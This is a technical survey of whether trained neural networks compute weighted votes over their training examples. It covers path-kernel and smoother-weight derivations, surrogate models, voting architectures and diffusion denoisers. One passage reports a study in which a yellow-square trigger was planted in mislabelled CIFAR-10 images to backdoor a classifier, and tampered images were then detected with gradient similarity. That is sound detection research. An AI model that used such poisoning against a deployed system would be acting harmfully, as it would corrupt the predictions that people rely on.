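Domingos's theorem also covers networks whose tangent kernel changes during training. It assumes gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, so that the parameters move continuously. The total loss $L=\sum_i \ell(y_i,f(x_i))$ adds up a penalty $\ell$ for the gap between output and label on each example. The network's output after training time $t$ is $f_t(x)$, and $\ell'_i(t)$ is the rate at which the penalty on example $i$ changes as the output for that example rises. The derivation mainly uses the chain rule.

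1. Under gradient flow, the parameters move directly against the gradient of the loss:
$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla_\theta L$$
2. The output for a new input $x$ changes over time only because the parameters change, so
$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=\nabla_\theta f_t(x)\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla_\theta f_t(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta L$$
3. Each example's penalty depends on the parameters only through the output for that example. Applying the chain rule again gives
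$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_i \ell'_i(t)\,\nabla_\theta f_t(x_i)$$
4. Substituting this into step 2 produces dot products of gradients, which are tangent kernels:
$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i \ell'_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)$$
5. Adding up the changes from the start of training to time $T$ gives
$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)-\sum_i\int_0^T \ell'_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt$$

This is already a sum over training examples. To give it the form of a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel, $K(x,x_i)=\int_0^T K_t(x,x_i)\,dt$, which is the tangent kernel added up over the whole course of training. He then multiplies and divides each term by it:

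$$f_T(x)=\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i)+b,\qquad a_i=-\frac{\int_0^T \ell'_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt}{\int_0^T K_t(x,x_i)\,dt},\qquad b=f_0(x)$$

The proof works for any model whose output varies smoothly with its parameters, regardless of the number of layers or the kind of data. Training usually uses a random subset of the examples at each step, and Domingos allows for this by counting an example only at steps whose subset includes it.

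### What the coefficients contain

The term $-\ell'_i$ for the squared-error penalty $\frac{1}{2}(y_i-f(x_i))^2$ is the residual $y_i-f_t(x_i)$, the label minus the current output. The coefficients in Domingos's sum are therefore averages of residuals, whereas the coefficients in a vote are labels.

The difference appears even with finite steps in the model $f(x)=wx$. Start at $w=0$, with one training example at $x=1$ labelled 1 and another at $x=2$ labelled 0, and take steps of size 0.1. The first residuals are 1 and 0, so only the first example affects the first step, which moves $w$ to 0.1 and raises the output at the query $x=3$ from 0 to 0.3. The residuals are now 0.9 and −0.2, so the second step adds 0.1 × (0.9 × 3 − 0.2 × 6) = 0.15 to the output at the query. The second example's contribution has gone from zero to negative, although its label and its similarity to the query have not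 changed.

With squared error, a training example adds nothing to Domingos's sum at any point in training when the model's output for it equals its label, even if it closely resembles the new input. In a vote, the example would still count in full.

For cross-entropy, Domingos takes the output to be the probability of the correct label, $p_i$, and $1/p_i$ replaces the residual. An example's momentary coefficient is 10 when the model assigns its correct label a probability of 0.1, and falls to about 1.1 when that probability reaches 0.9. These coefficients are always positive, but the kernels they multiply can be negative.

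Each coefficient $a_i$ is an average over training time, weighted by the tangent kernel between the example and the new input, so it also depends on that input. Suppose an example's residual is 1 in the first half of training and 0.2 in the second, with each half lasting one unit of time. The table gives the resulting coefficient for three new inputs.

| Tangent kernel in each half | Path kernel | Coefficient $a_i$ | Contribution to the output |
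|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 1, then 3 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1, then −1 | 0 | undefined | 0.8 |

The first two queries are equally similar to the example by the path kernel, but the example contributes twice as much to one as to the other. For the third query, the path kernel is zero, so the division fails, although the example still contributes 0.8. This is a small gap in the theorem's last step and does not affect the undivided sum in step 5.

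Domingos argues that the coefficients still act much like example weights in ordinary kernel machines, because examples that the loss is more sensitive to during training get more weight. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, object that coefficients which vary with the query are hard to interpret. They prefer to stop at the undivided sum, where the residuals depend only on the training examples and the query enters only through the tangent kernel and the starting output. They take the proof's real result to be step 4, that the *rate of change* of the network is exactly a kernel machine at each moment of training. This result is more modest but more useful. It describes how a network learns at each instant without implying that the finished network has one fixed measure of similarity.

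### The kernel depends on the labels

The path kernel adds up gradients at every parameter setting the network passed through during training. The labels help determine that path, so they help determine the kernel.

Domingos draws nearly the opposite lesson. He argues that the theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of its data, because the features are "the gradients of a predefined function". The function is predefined in the sense that the network's design is fixed before training. But its gradients depend on the current parameters, so training can change which inputs have similar gradients. The theorem therefore allows for feature learning, whose effects are included in the kernel.

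Morel and colleagues observed this in a network trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 4. They plotted each image according to its gradients. After training, the five kinds of digit formed well-separated groups, but images of the digits 5 to 9, which the network had never seen, did not form distinct groups of their own. The close match between the groups and the training labels suggests that the gradients' description of images is learned during training rather than ready-made.

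A network can also match its own tangent kernel well almost automatically. Courtois and colleagues point out that if the last layer multiplies the previous layer's values by weights and adds a constant, the gradients with respect to those weights are the previous layer's values. The network's output is therefore an exact weighted sum of its own gradient features. They trained a small network to tell points on a circle from points well inside it, then fitted a linear classifier to the network's gradients. The classifier got every point right and drew nearly the same boundary as the network. The algebra guarantees that some linear classifier on those features can do this, so the result is not evidence of voting. A more demanding test would use a simpler kernel chosen without the trained network.

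### Finite steps and practical training methods

Real training takes finite steps, so the sum is usually only approximate, because gradients can change during a step. Suppose the model $f(x)=wx+w^2x^2$ starts at $w=0$ and trains on one example, at $x=1$ with label 2, with a step size of 0.1. The residual is 2 and the gradient at $x=1$ is 1, so $w$ moves to 0.2. The starting gradient at $x=2$ is 2, which gives a predicted output of $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ there. The actual output is 0.56, because the gradient at $x=2$ grew during the step.

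Halving the step size cuts the error in each step from 0.16 to 0.04, but training takes about twice as many steps, so the total error roughly halves. Courtois and colleagues prove more generally that the total error is at most on the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. For linear regression, the total error is zero because the gradients never change.

In 2023, Bell and colleagues removed the error with a version that is exact for finite steps. It works because the change in an output equals the parameter change multiplied by the average gradient along the straight line between the old and new parameters. In the example, the average gradient at $x=2$ is 2.8, and 0.2 × 2.8 gives exactly 0.56. But the kernel then combines the query's average gradient with the training example's gradient at the start of the step. Swapping the two inputs can therefore change the score, which is odd for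 a measure of similarity.

Practical training methods cause a further complication, because few of them are plain gradient descent. Courtois and colleagues could not derive a version of the theorem for Adam, a popular method that sets a separate step size for each parameter. Morel and colleagues have since done so, and their 2026 work covers several methods:

- With random subsets of examples, the formula gives the network's average output over many possible training runs, with an error of the order of the step size.
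- With momentum, which carries part of each step over into later ones, the kernel compares the query's current gradient with the examples' past gradients. Older gradients count for exponentially less.
- With RMSprop and Adam, some parameters count for more than others in the dot product. The error for Adam is of the order of the *square root* of the step size, which is a much weaker guarantee. For a step size of 0.0001, the square root is 0.01.

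They also derive two further corrections. One comes from the curvature of the loss and again has a term for each training example, a kernel multiplied by a loss derivative. The other comes from choosing the subsets randomly and depends on how the noise in the steps interacts with the curvature of the network's output. Morel and colleagues regard both as preserving the structure of interpolation between examples, but that description fits the first much better. In their numerical tests, the remaining errors shrank with the step size at the rates the theory predicts.

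They interpret the network as storing residuals during training and retrieving them to make a prediction, which is then a "weighted average" of those residuals. "Average" is a loose term here, because the weights can be negative and the derivation doesn't require them to add up to one.

### From residuals to label weights

Residuals depend on labels, so one can keep substituting until only the labels and the network's starting outputs are left. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, do this for finite steps. They write the trained network as its starting output plus the change made by each training step, and use the tangent kernel at that step to approximate each change. With squared error, the first change is a weighted sum of the labels and the starting outputs. The second depends on the labels and on the outputs after the first step, which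 are themselves weighted sums of the same things. Repeating the substitution for every step gives

$$f_T(x)\approx s(x)\,\mathbf{y}+c(x)$$

where $s(x)$ lists the smoother weights, one for each training label, and $c(x)$ is what remains of the starting outputs. The weights follow a simple recursion. If $S_{t-1}$ is the table of smoother weights for the training inputs themselves after $t-1$ steps, and every step uses all the examples with step size $\eta$, then

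$$s_t(x)=s_{t-1}(x)+\eta\,K_{t-1}(x,D)\,(I-S_{t-1})$$

The factor $I-S_{t-1}$ removes what the network has already learned, so that each step acts only on the remaining residuals.

We can do this by hand for $f(x)=wx$ with two training examples, $x=1$ and $x=2$, whose labels $y_1$ and $y_2$ are left as unknowns. If training starts at $w=0$ with step size 0.1, the first step gives $w=0.1y_1+0.2y_2$, so the output at $x=3$ is $0.3y_1+0.6y_2$. (Jeffares and colleagues average the loss over examples instead of summing it, which would halve both weights.) The table continues the calculation.

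| Steps | Weight of first label | Weight of second label | Sum of weights | Output at $x=3$ for labels 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 1.05 | 1.575 | 0.525 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 0.60 |

In a vote, the weights would add up to one in every row, but these weights don't. At $x=-3$ they all change sign. After one step they are −0.3 and −0.6, so raising either training example's label *lowers* the prediction. At $x=0$ both weights are zero, so the labels have no influence.

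This sum also divides credit among the examples differently from Domingos's. After one step, the second example has the larger label weight at $x=3$, but it contributes nothing in the sum over residuals. Both sums give an output of 0.3, so how much an example contributed depends on which sum is used.

### How well does the approximation work?

Jeffares and colleagues tested their approximation on a network with three layers, each 200 units wide, trained to tell 3s from 5s on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They measured the average gap between the real and approximate outputs on 1,000 other images. For small learning rates (the step size in training), the gap was negligible. The approximation was also orders of magnitude more accurate than the usual shortcut of keeping the gradients fixed at their starting values. This is further evidence that the tangent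 kernel changed during training, even in a small network on an easy task.

The approximation is less accurate at higher learning rates, because larger steps give the gradients more room to change within a step. AdamW, a variant of Adam, makes larger updates than plain gradient descent and so needed a lower rate. In a related experiment, Jeffares and colleagues wanted to reproduce an earlier finding about networks that start to do well on new images long after they have fitted the training images. To keep the approximation accurate, they had to cut the original learning rate by a factor of ten and build up to the lower rate gradually, which made the delayed improvement look less extreme. A network trained at a low enough rate for the formula to hold may therefore behave somewhat differently from the original network.

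The calculation also takes a lot of compute, because it needs the gradient for every training and test input at every step. Jeffares and colleagues say it is probably impractical for extremely large networks without further approximations.

Smoother weights are still useful within these limits. Jeffares and colleagues trained networks of increasing width to distinguish cats from dogs, and summed the squared smoother weights for each image. Once the networks were wide enough to fit all the training labels, widening them further increased this sum for training images but reduced it for new ones. Larger networks therefore used less extreme weights on new images, even as they fitted the training images more closely. When weights are non-negative and add up to one, as in a vote, one divided by this sum is the effective number of neighbours. That interpretation fails when weights can be negative.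 For example, weights of 2 and −1 add up to one but would imply 0.2 neighbours.

Gradient boosting builds a predictor by adding many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that remain. Jeffares and colleagues show that its formula has the same structure as their formula for neural networks, but with a better-behaved kernel. Two inputs are similar in a tree if they end up in the same leaf, so the similarities lie between zero and one and add up to one across the training examples. Tangent kernels have no such limits. On tabular housing data, the network's accuracy fell faster than the trees' as the test set contained more unusual inputs, and the network's kernel values grew well beyond those seen in training. The trees' predictions are not plain votes over the labels either, because each tree averages the remaining errors.

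### Probabilities and cross-entropy

The derivation of smoother weights used squared error, but classifiers normally train with cross-entropy. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?*, extend the method to this case. For two labels, coded 0 and 1, the derivative of the cross-entropy penalty with respect to the predicted probability $p_i$ is

$$\frac{p_i-y_i}{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

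This is the squared-error derivative divided by $p_i(1-p_i)$, so the extra factor can go into the kernel and the same recursion applies as before. Allerbo and Schön prove that when the derivatives are bounded, the gap between the network and the weighted sum is at most a constant times the learning rate. The formula is exact if the modified kernel stays constant.

With cross-entropy, the kernel in the weighted-vote hypothesis generally does not stay fixed, even in the infinite-width limit, because the hypothesis is about probabilities. Classifiers usually turn an unrestricted score into a probability with an S-shaped function, and Jeffares and colleagues show that this multiplies the tangent kernel by $p(1-p)$ for both the query and the training example. The training example's factor cancels with the same factor in the denominator of the cross-entropy derivative, but the query's factor remains.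 It is 0.25 when the model gives the query a probability of 0.5, and about 0.01 at 0.99. So even if the kernel for the scores stayed constant, the kernel for the probabilities would change as the network became more confident.

Allerbo and Schön's formula departs further from a vote when there are more than two labels. In a vote, each training example has a single weight that applies to every label. The formula instead gives each example a table of weights, because the example's "cat" entry can affect the network's output for "dog" or "truck" as well as for "cat".

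Allerbo and Schön also built networks whose smoother weights do not depend on the true labels. They trained each network on random labels while recording its smoother weights, then applied the recorded weights to the true labels. Their rule for when to stop training also does not use the true labels. The table shows median accuracy over ten runs, each with 500 training images and 100 test images.

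| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Network, ordinary training | 82% | 32% |
| Network, weights from random labels | 75% | 33% |
| Random forest, ordinary training | 83% | 33% |
| Random forest, random labels | 29% | 21% |

Guessing would get 10% right. Weights that ignore the labels can therefore give predictions about as good as an ordinary network's, at least on this scale. Random forests lose far more accuracy, presumably because they use the labels to decide how to divide the inputs.

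But this network had only one hidden layer and was trained on very little data. Its 33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far below the 96% of the WideResNets in the label-noise experiments, and the advantage of learning which inputs are similar may only appear at that larger scale. The two kinds of network may also make different predictions despite their similar accuracy. The experiment shows that one can build a useful network with label-independent weights, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training ever produces one.

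### What the identity supports

Domingos's theorem and its successors support the algebraic reading of the hypothesis, that a network trained by gradient descent can be rewritten as a sum over its training examples. The rewrite is exact in the limit of small steps. For finite steps, it is approximate or uses a modified kernel.

The statistical reading also requires the sum to have non-negative weights that add up to one, or at least to produce the same probabilities as a sum that does. The derivation guarantees neither, and $f(x)=wx$ has neither property. A particular network might still behave like a vote, but one would have to check by comparing its outputs with those of an actual kernel smoother.

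The final parameters are the starting values plus a sum of contributions from the training examples, which Domingos describes as a superposition. This appears to give the mechanistic reading some support. Running the network gives the same output as matching the query against every example with the path kernel, but the two calculations are different. Computing the path kernel requires the query's gradient at every parameter setting the network passed through during training, and the finished network contains only the last of these settings.

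The sum depends on how the network was trained as well as on its final weights. Starting from $w=0$, one step of size 0.1 on an example at $x=1$ with label 1 gives $w=0.1$. One step of the same size on an example at $x=2$ with label 0.5 also gives $w=0.1$. The two finished models are identical, but their sums contain different examples.

The theorem also doesn't limit what kind of procedure a network can learn. Courtois and colleagues used plain gradient descent to train a small network on strings of 64 positions, each with two marks, to decide whether the middle position lay between the marks. After training on 1,024 strings, the network classified all 2,016 possible strings correctly. They conclude that it had found an optimal algorithm. They also trained a larger image network to fill in the outlines of shapes. It was almost perfect on shapes like those in its training data but failed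 on much more complicated ones. They see this failure as support for Domingos's view that networks can only interpolate between known examples. But similar algebra applies to both networks, so it cannot explain why one found a general rule and the other did not.

The causal reading fails for two reasons. The first applies even when the kernel never changes. Training $f(x)=wx$ to completion on the same two examples gives an output of 0.6 at $x=3$. The second example's term in the sum over labels is 1.2 × 0 = 0, so deleting it would leave the prediction at 0.6. Retraining without that example, however, gives $w=1$ and an output of 3. The second example had lowered the slope by reducing the first example's weight, which rises from 0.6 to 3 when the second is removed. With a fixed kernel, one can predict this change only by solving the whole problem again for the remaining examples, whereas removing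 a vote only requires deleting one term and rescaling the others.

The second reason is that new labels can change the kernel itself. Suppose the earlier model $f(x)=wx+w^2x^2$ starts at $w=0$ and is trained to completion with very small steps on a single example at $x=1$ with label 2. It ends at $w=1$, and its output at $x=2$ is 6, so the label has a smoother weight of 3. If that weight stayed the same, changing the label to 6 would give an output of 18, but retraining gives $w=2$ and an output of 20. The larger label moves $w$ further, and the gradients at both inputs grow as it moves. The correct smoother weight depends on the path that training takes with the new label, and in general the only sure way to get that path is to retrain. Keeping the old smoother weights may still be a good approximation for small changes to the data, but how good it is depends on the network and can't be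 determined from the identity alone.

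## Which measure of similarity makes a weighted vote match a network?

Researchers have measured the similarity between inputs using pixel values, a network's internal features and the gradients of its output, and have compared predictors built on each measure with real networks. Many of these predictors use fitted coefficients that can be negative, so even a perfect match would show that the network resembles kernel regression, not a vote. Networks with a built-in vote come closer to the hypothesis, and so do image generators, because the best possible solution to their training problem is a vote.

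Raw pixel distance is an unpromising measure of similarity. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2019) point out in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* that a small shift or rotation, barely noticeable to a person, can change this distance a lot. It also carries no information about whether two pictures show the same kind of object.

### Last-layer features

The last layer of a classifier takes a list of numbers $f(x)$, the features of the input, and multiplies it by a table of weights $\Theta$ to get a score for each label. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, showed that these scores are an exact sum over training examples under two conditions. Training must include a penalty $\lambda\|\Theta\|^2$ on the last layer's weights, and it must have reached a point where the gradient is zero. At such a point, the pull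 of the penalty exactly balances the pull of the $n$ training examples:

$$2\lambda\Theta=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_i}\,f(x_i)^\top$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $s_i$ lists its scores. Multiplying both sides by the features of a new input $x$ gives its scores:

$$s(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\big(f(x_i)\cdot f(x)\big),\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_i}$$

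With cross-entropy, $\alpha_i$ is proportional to the label minus the predicted probability. The coefficients are therefore residuals, as in Domingos's sum, rather than votes. A training example labeled "cat" has a positive coefficient for "cat" and a negative one for every other label.

Yeh and colleagues call the training examples with the largest positive or negative terms "representer points". The negative ones can help explain a mistake. When one network labelled an antelope as a deer, the training images that counted most against "antelope" showed antelopes with other animals but were labelled as the other animal.

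To check the formula, Yeh and colleagues refitted the last layer of VGG-16, a trained image classifier, with the penalty so that its outputs on CIFAR-10 stayed close to the original ones. The probabilities from the sum had a Pearson correlation of almost 1 with those from the original network, on both training and test images. This is weak evidence that the network's predictions are a vote, because the layer was refitted to match the network's outputs, and the sum equals the refitted layer's output by algebra. The formula uses the original network's outputs as the target in place of the training labels.

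A high Pearson correlation is also easy to get when most probabilities are near 0 or 1. For example, if two classifiers always choose one of ten equally common labels with complete certainty and agree on 95% of images, the correlation across all their outputs is about 0.94. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes another limitation, which is that representer points depend only on the final layer's features and ignore the rest of the model.

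### Gradients of the whole network

Charpiat and colleagues measure similarity with the trained network's tangent kernel, divided by the lengths of the two gradients so that the score lies between −1 and 1. The gradient combines the activity in every layer, weighted by how much that activity affects the output, so there is no need to choose a layer. They prove that, for most ordinary network designs, two inputs with a similarity of exactly 1 get the same output. In their experiments the score was very rarely negative, which removes one practical obstacle to using it in a vote.

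Charpiat and colleagues used this similarity to explain how a network could become more accurate than its training labels. The network learned to align satellite photographs with maps of buildings, although the maps in its training data were misaligned. After three rounds of training, each using the previous round's corrections as labels, the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5. They attribute this to the network averaging over the labels of similar examples. Averaging $n$ labels with independent errors divides the typical error by $\sqrt{n}$, so a fivefold improvement would take about 25 labels. A vote spread over many examples behaves this way, unlike the classifiers that reproduced planted errors on new images. But Charpiat and colleagues did not build a predictor from their similarity scores, so they could not compare such a predictor's outputs with the network's.

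Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, did build one. Their surrogate (a simpler model that stands in for the network) gives each label a score

$$s_c(x)=\sum_i W_{c,i}\,\kappa(x,x_i)+b_c$$

and turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way. The kernel $\kappa$ compares the trained network's gradients at the two inputs and divides by their lengths. The coefficients $W_{c,i}$ come from fitting the surrogate to the original training labels, without using the network's outputs. This makes it a fairer test than refitting the last layer, although the similarity itself still comes from the finished network.

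Engel and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the probabilities that the network and its surrogate gave to the correct label. This correlation is the share of pairs of test inputs that the two models rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.78 therefore means they agree on about 89% of pairs. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.88, and the surrogate's accuracy was within 2.2 percentage points of the network's.

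The next table compares four kernels on two of these networks. ResNet18 classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, and BERT, a small language model, classifies sentences as grammatically acceptable or not. "Shared mistakes" measures the extent to which the weighted vote and the network give the same wrong answers to the same inputs.

| Similarity | ResNet18: rank correlation | ResNet18: shared mistakes | BERT: rank correlation | BERT: shared mistakes |
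|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, divided by length | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Gradients, not divided | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Features from several layers | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Last-layer features | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

Gradient kernels best reproduce the network's ranking of inputs by probability. On BERT, however, the last-layer surrogate has the worst or nearly the worst ranking but shares the most mistakes with the network, so the best kernel depends on what one wants to reproduce. Rank correlation is also a weak test of the weighted-vote hypothesis, because a surrogate that puts all the inputs in the same order as the network scores a perfect 1 even if it outputs 0.6 wherever the network outputs 0.99.

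The kernels differed much more clearly when the network had a planted fault. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels to a single target label, so that a network trained on them gave that label to any picture with the square. They then flagged a new image as tampered with if at least three of its five most similar training images had the square. With gradient similarity, this test caught every tampered image with almost no false alarms. With last-layer features, it caught about half, and fewer than 2% of the images it flagged had the square. The last-layer surrogate was also 81 percentage points less accurate than the network on tampered images, but only 3.5 points less on clean ones. A surrogate can therefore be nearly as accurate as the network on ordinary inputs and still miss an important part of what the network learned.

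In all of Engel and colleagues' examples, contributions to the sum were spread over the whole training set rather than dominated by a few images. They attribute this partly to dividing by the gradients' lengths. They warn that showing only the five most similar images, as many explanation tools do, could be misleading. Computing the full gradient kernel for ResNet18 took 389 hours on their hardware. Compressing each gradient to 10,240 numbers by random projection cut this to about an hour and lowered the rank correlation only from 0.78 to 0.74.

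### What it costs to build in a vote

*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* trains a network to predict by a weighted vote, rather than approximating a finished network with one. The similarity kernel is Gaussian with a fixed width, so training can change only the features that it compares. At each training step, the model predicts the label of every example in a small batch from a vote of the other examples in the batch. After training, it predicts from a vote of the whole training set.

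On eight of nine datasets, covering tables, images and text, the voting network's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of that of an ordinary network of the same size. On CIFAR-10, the voting network scored 89.7% and the ordinary network 89.8%. On the ninth dataset, which was about forest cover, the scores were 76.0% and 77.4%. The voting network's probabilities were about as well calibrated as the ordinary network's. These results weaken the objection that votes are too crude to match modern classifiers, at least at this scale. They don't show that ordinary networks vote, because the voting networks were built so that they could only predict that way.

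A few of the closest training examples are usually enough to predict the label. On CIFAR-10, the single closest training image had the label chosen by the full vote 96% of the time. With 20 categories of programming questions, the figure was 81%, rising only to 89% with the 100 closest questions. However, one usually has to count a substantial proportion of the training set before the remaining votes can no longer change the winner. Most of the heavily weighted neighbours agree because training pulls examples with the same label together, which means the similarity measure already contains much of the information about the label.

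### Votes among examples in the prompt

Some models for tabular data, such as TabPFN, are transformers that receive a whole labelled table in their prompt and predict the labels of new rows without changing their parameters. In *In-Context Learning of Soft Nearest Neighbor Classifiers for Intelligible Tabular Machine Learning*, Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger (2025) trained a model of this kind, SoftKNN-ICL, on 24.6 million synthetic datasets. Its last step is a weighted vote over the rows in the prompt.

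On 30 real datasets, SoftKNN-ICL scored an AUC of 0.880. For two labels, AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. TabForestPFN, which has the same kind of synthetic training data but no built-in vote, scored 0.882, and TabPFN scored 0.886. The table compares the results when only the most similar rows voted with those of ordinary nearest neighbours using distance between the columns.

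| Rows that vote | SoftKNN-ICL | Ordinary nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.846 | 0.827 |
| 10 | 0.861 | not tested |
| All | 0.880 | not applicable |

Learned similarity helps, but most of the improvement comes from including more rows in the vote. On toy problems, Koshil and colleagues also found that the size of the neighbourhood changed with the data. The model relied on a few rows where the nearest labels were consistent and spread its weights over many more where they were noisy. A kernel smoother with a single bandwidth can't adjust its neighbourhood in this way.

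*Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) made a similar change to another model, TabICL, and tested the result, KernelICL, on 55 datasets with two labels. The voting versions had a mean accuracy between 82.79% and 82.88%. A version with the same additional training but an ordinary last layer got 82.91%, so voting lowered accuracy by at most 0.12 percentage points. The original TabICL got 83.05%, or 83.33% when it averaged several predictions.

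Perplexity, $\exp(-\sum_i w_i\log w_i)$, measures how concentrated the weights are, and equals 5 if five rows share the vote equally. With the kernel's width chosen for accuracy, the perplexity was between 11% and 29% of the number of rows. In a table of 1,000 rows, this is like having 110 to 290 equal voters, far too many for a doctor to check before accepting a diagnosis. Narrower kernels were easier to inspect but less accurate. At the same level of concentration, KernelICL with plain neighbour counting was still about five percentage points more accurate than ordinary nearest neighbours. On a diabetes dataset, its neighbours were especially close in blood glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors, whereas the ordinary method treated all the columns roughly equally.

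In both models, the examples that vote are in the prompt. The synthetic datasets used for training only shape the measure of similarity. In this respect the models resemble language models with a retrieval system attached, and they provide little evidence about whether a network's predictions are votes over the examples it was trained on.

Even for the rows in the prompt, the vote doesn't predict how the output would change if the data changed. Both models process the labelled table before they compute any similarities, so the labels affect the weights, as they do in a random forest. Miftachov and colleagues can report exactly how much each row counted in a prediction, but they would still have to run the model again to find out what it would have predicted without that row.

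### Image generators: the best answer is an exact vote

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Training adds Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ to an image $x_i$ to get a noisy image $z$, then adjusts the network so that its output $D(z)$ is close to $x_i$ in squared error.

For a finite training set, we can work out which output gives the lowest possible loss:

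1. Many training images could have produced the same noisy image $z$. If $p_i$ is the probability that it came from $x_i$, the expected squared error of an output $D$ is $\sum_i p_i\|D-x_i\|^2$.
2. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $D$ is zero, so $\sum_i p_i(D-x_i)=0$. The probabilities add up to one, which gives $D=\sum_i p_i x_i$.
3. Suppose that training uses every image equally often. Gaussian noise turns $x_i$ into $z$ with a probability density proportional to $\exp(-\|z-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. By Bayes' rule, dividing each of these densities by their total gives $p_i$.

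The best possible output is therefore

$$D^*(z)=\frac{\sum_i \exp\left(-\|z-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)x_i}{\sum_i \exp\left(-\|z-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}$$

This is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, with clean images in place of labels and the noise level as the bandwidth. The kind of noise determines the kernel, so nobody can choose it after seeing the network's outputs.

Suppose the training set has two one-pixel images, with values 0 and 1, and the noisy pixel is 0.6. At a noise level of 1, the best output is 0.52, close to a plain average. At a noise level of 0.3 it is 0.75, and at 0.1 it is above 0.9999, practically a copy of the second image. In larger images the squared differences add up over thousands of pixels, so a single training image can dominate the weighted average even at much higher noise levels.

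*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains why a generator that followed this formula would only reproduce its training images. Each step moves the noisy image towards the weighted average. If the noisy image gets closer to one training image, that training image's weight grows, so the next step pulls harder towards it. The kernel also narrows as the noise level falls, and by the end one training image has all the weight.

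Real diffusion models sometimes copy training images but usually make new ones, so they must miss the minimum of their training loss, and the exact vote over whole images describes them poorly. Different models also miss the minimum in much the same way. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) cites experiments in which separately trained models turned the same starting noise into nearly identical images, even when the models had different network designs or no training images in common. Exact votes over two separate sets of whole images would produce different images, unless the sets contained duplicates. The networks' outputs therefore seem to depend on smaller or more general patterns that both sets share.

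### Votes among patches

Kamb and Ganguli looked for those patterns in small patches. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across an image, so each output pixel depends mainly on input pixels nearby. They worked out the lowest-loss output for a network that can use only a patch $\Omega$ around each pixel $u$. In the notation above, it is

$$D(z)_u=\frac{\sum_i \exp\left(-\|z_\Omega-x_{i,\Omega}\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)x_{i,u}}{\sum_i \exp\left(-\|z_\Omega-x_{i,\Omega}\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}$$

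This is again a vote, but a separate one for each pixel, so different parts of the picture can follow different training images. In a second version, the patches can come from anywhere in the training images, because a convolutional network treats different positions alike.

When the training set is one black image and one white image, the whole-image vote can generate only those two images. With patches of three by three pixels, the formula can generate any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

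Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained convolutional networks, then compared the finished images. They calibrated the patch size at each noise level to the networks and fitted nothing else. The median $r^2$, the share of variation in pixel values that the formula accounted for, was between 0.89 and 0.96 for two network designs on handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces. For one of the designs, matching the network on celebrity faces required the version of the formula in which patches stay in place, probably because eyes and mouths appear in similar positions in every photograph.

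The formula also predicted mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the late stages of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, too small to show how many legs the rest of the picture already has. Predicting individual outputs, including odd ones, with little room for adjustment is much stronger evidence than matching an average error rate. But the images were small, and the votes come from patches, with a different kernel for each pixel, so the result does not support a vote over whole training examples.

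The match is weaker for networks with attention, which can combine information from distant parts of an image. On CIFAR-10, the patch formula had a median $r^2$ of 0.77 with such a network, compared with 0.48 for the whole-image vote. Where the formula produced a patchwork, the network often produced a recognisable object with similar colours in similar places. The formula therefore leaves out much of what makes the picture coherent. Kamb and Ganguli leave a full theory of attention to future work.

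Niedoba and colleagues put this method and two related ones into a single framework. They replace the squared distance between images with $\sum_j q_j(z_j-x_{i,j})^2$, where $q_j$ is the weight on pixel $j$. Earlier methods set each $q_j$ to 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it. When they allowed intermediate values and fitted them to a trained network's outputs, the error on new CIFAR-10 images fell for all three methods, most of all at intermediate noise levels, where it had been highest. During fitting, they had to exclude from the vote the image used to make each noisy input, because very large values of $q_j$ would otherwise have picked out that image and given a good fit for the wrong reason. Because the weights were fitted to the network's outputs, the result is partly a measurement of the network's similarity and less of an independent test.

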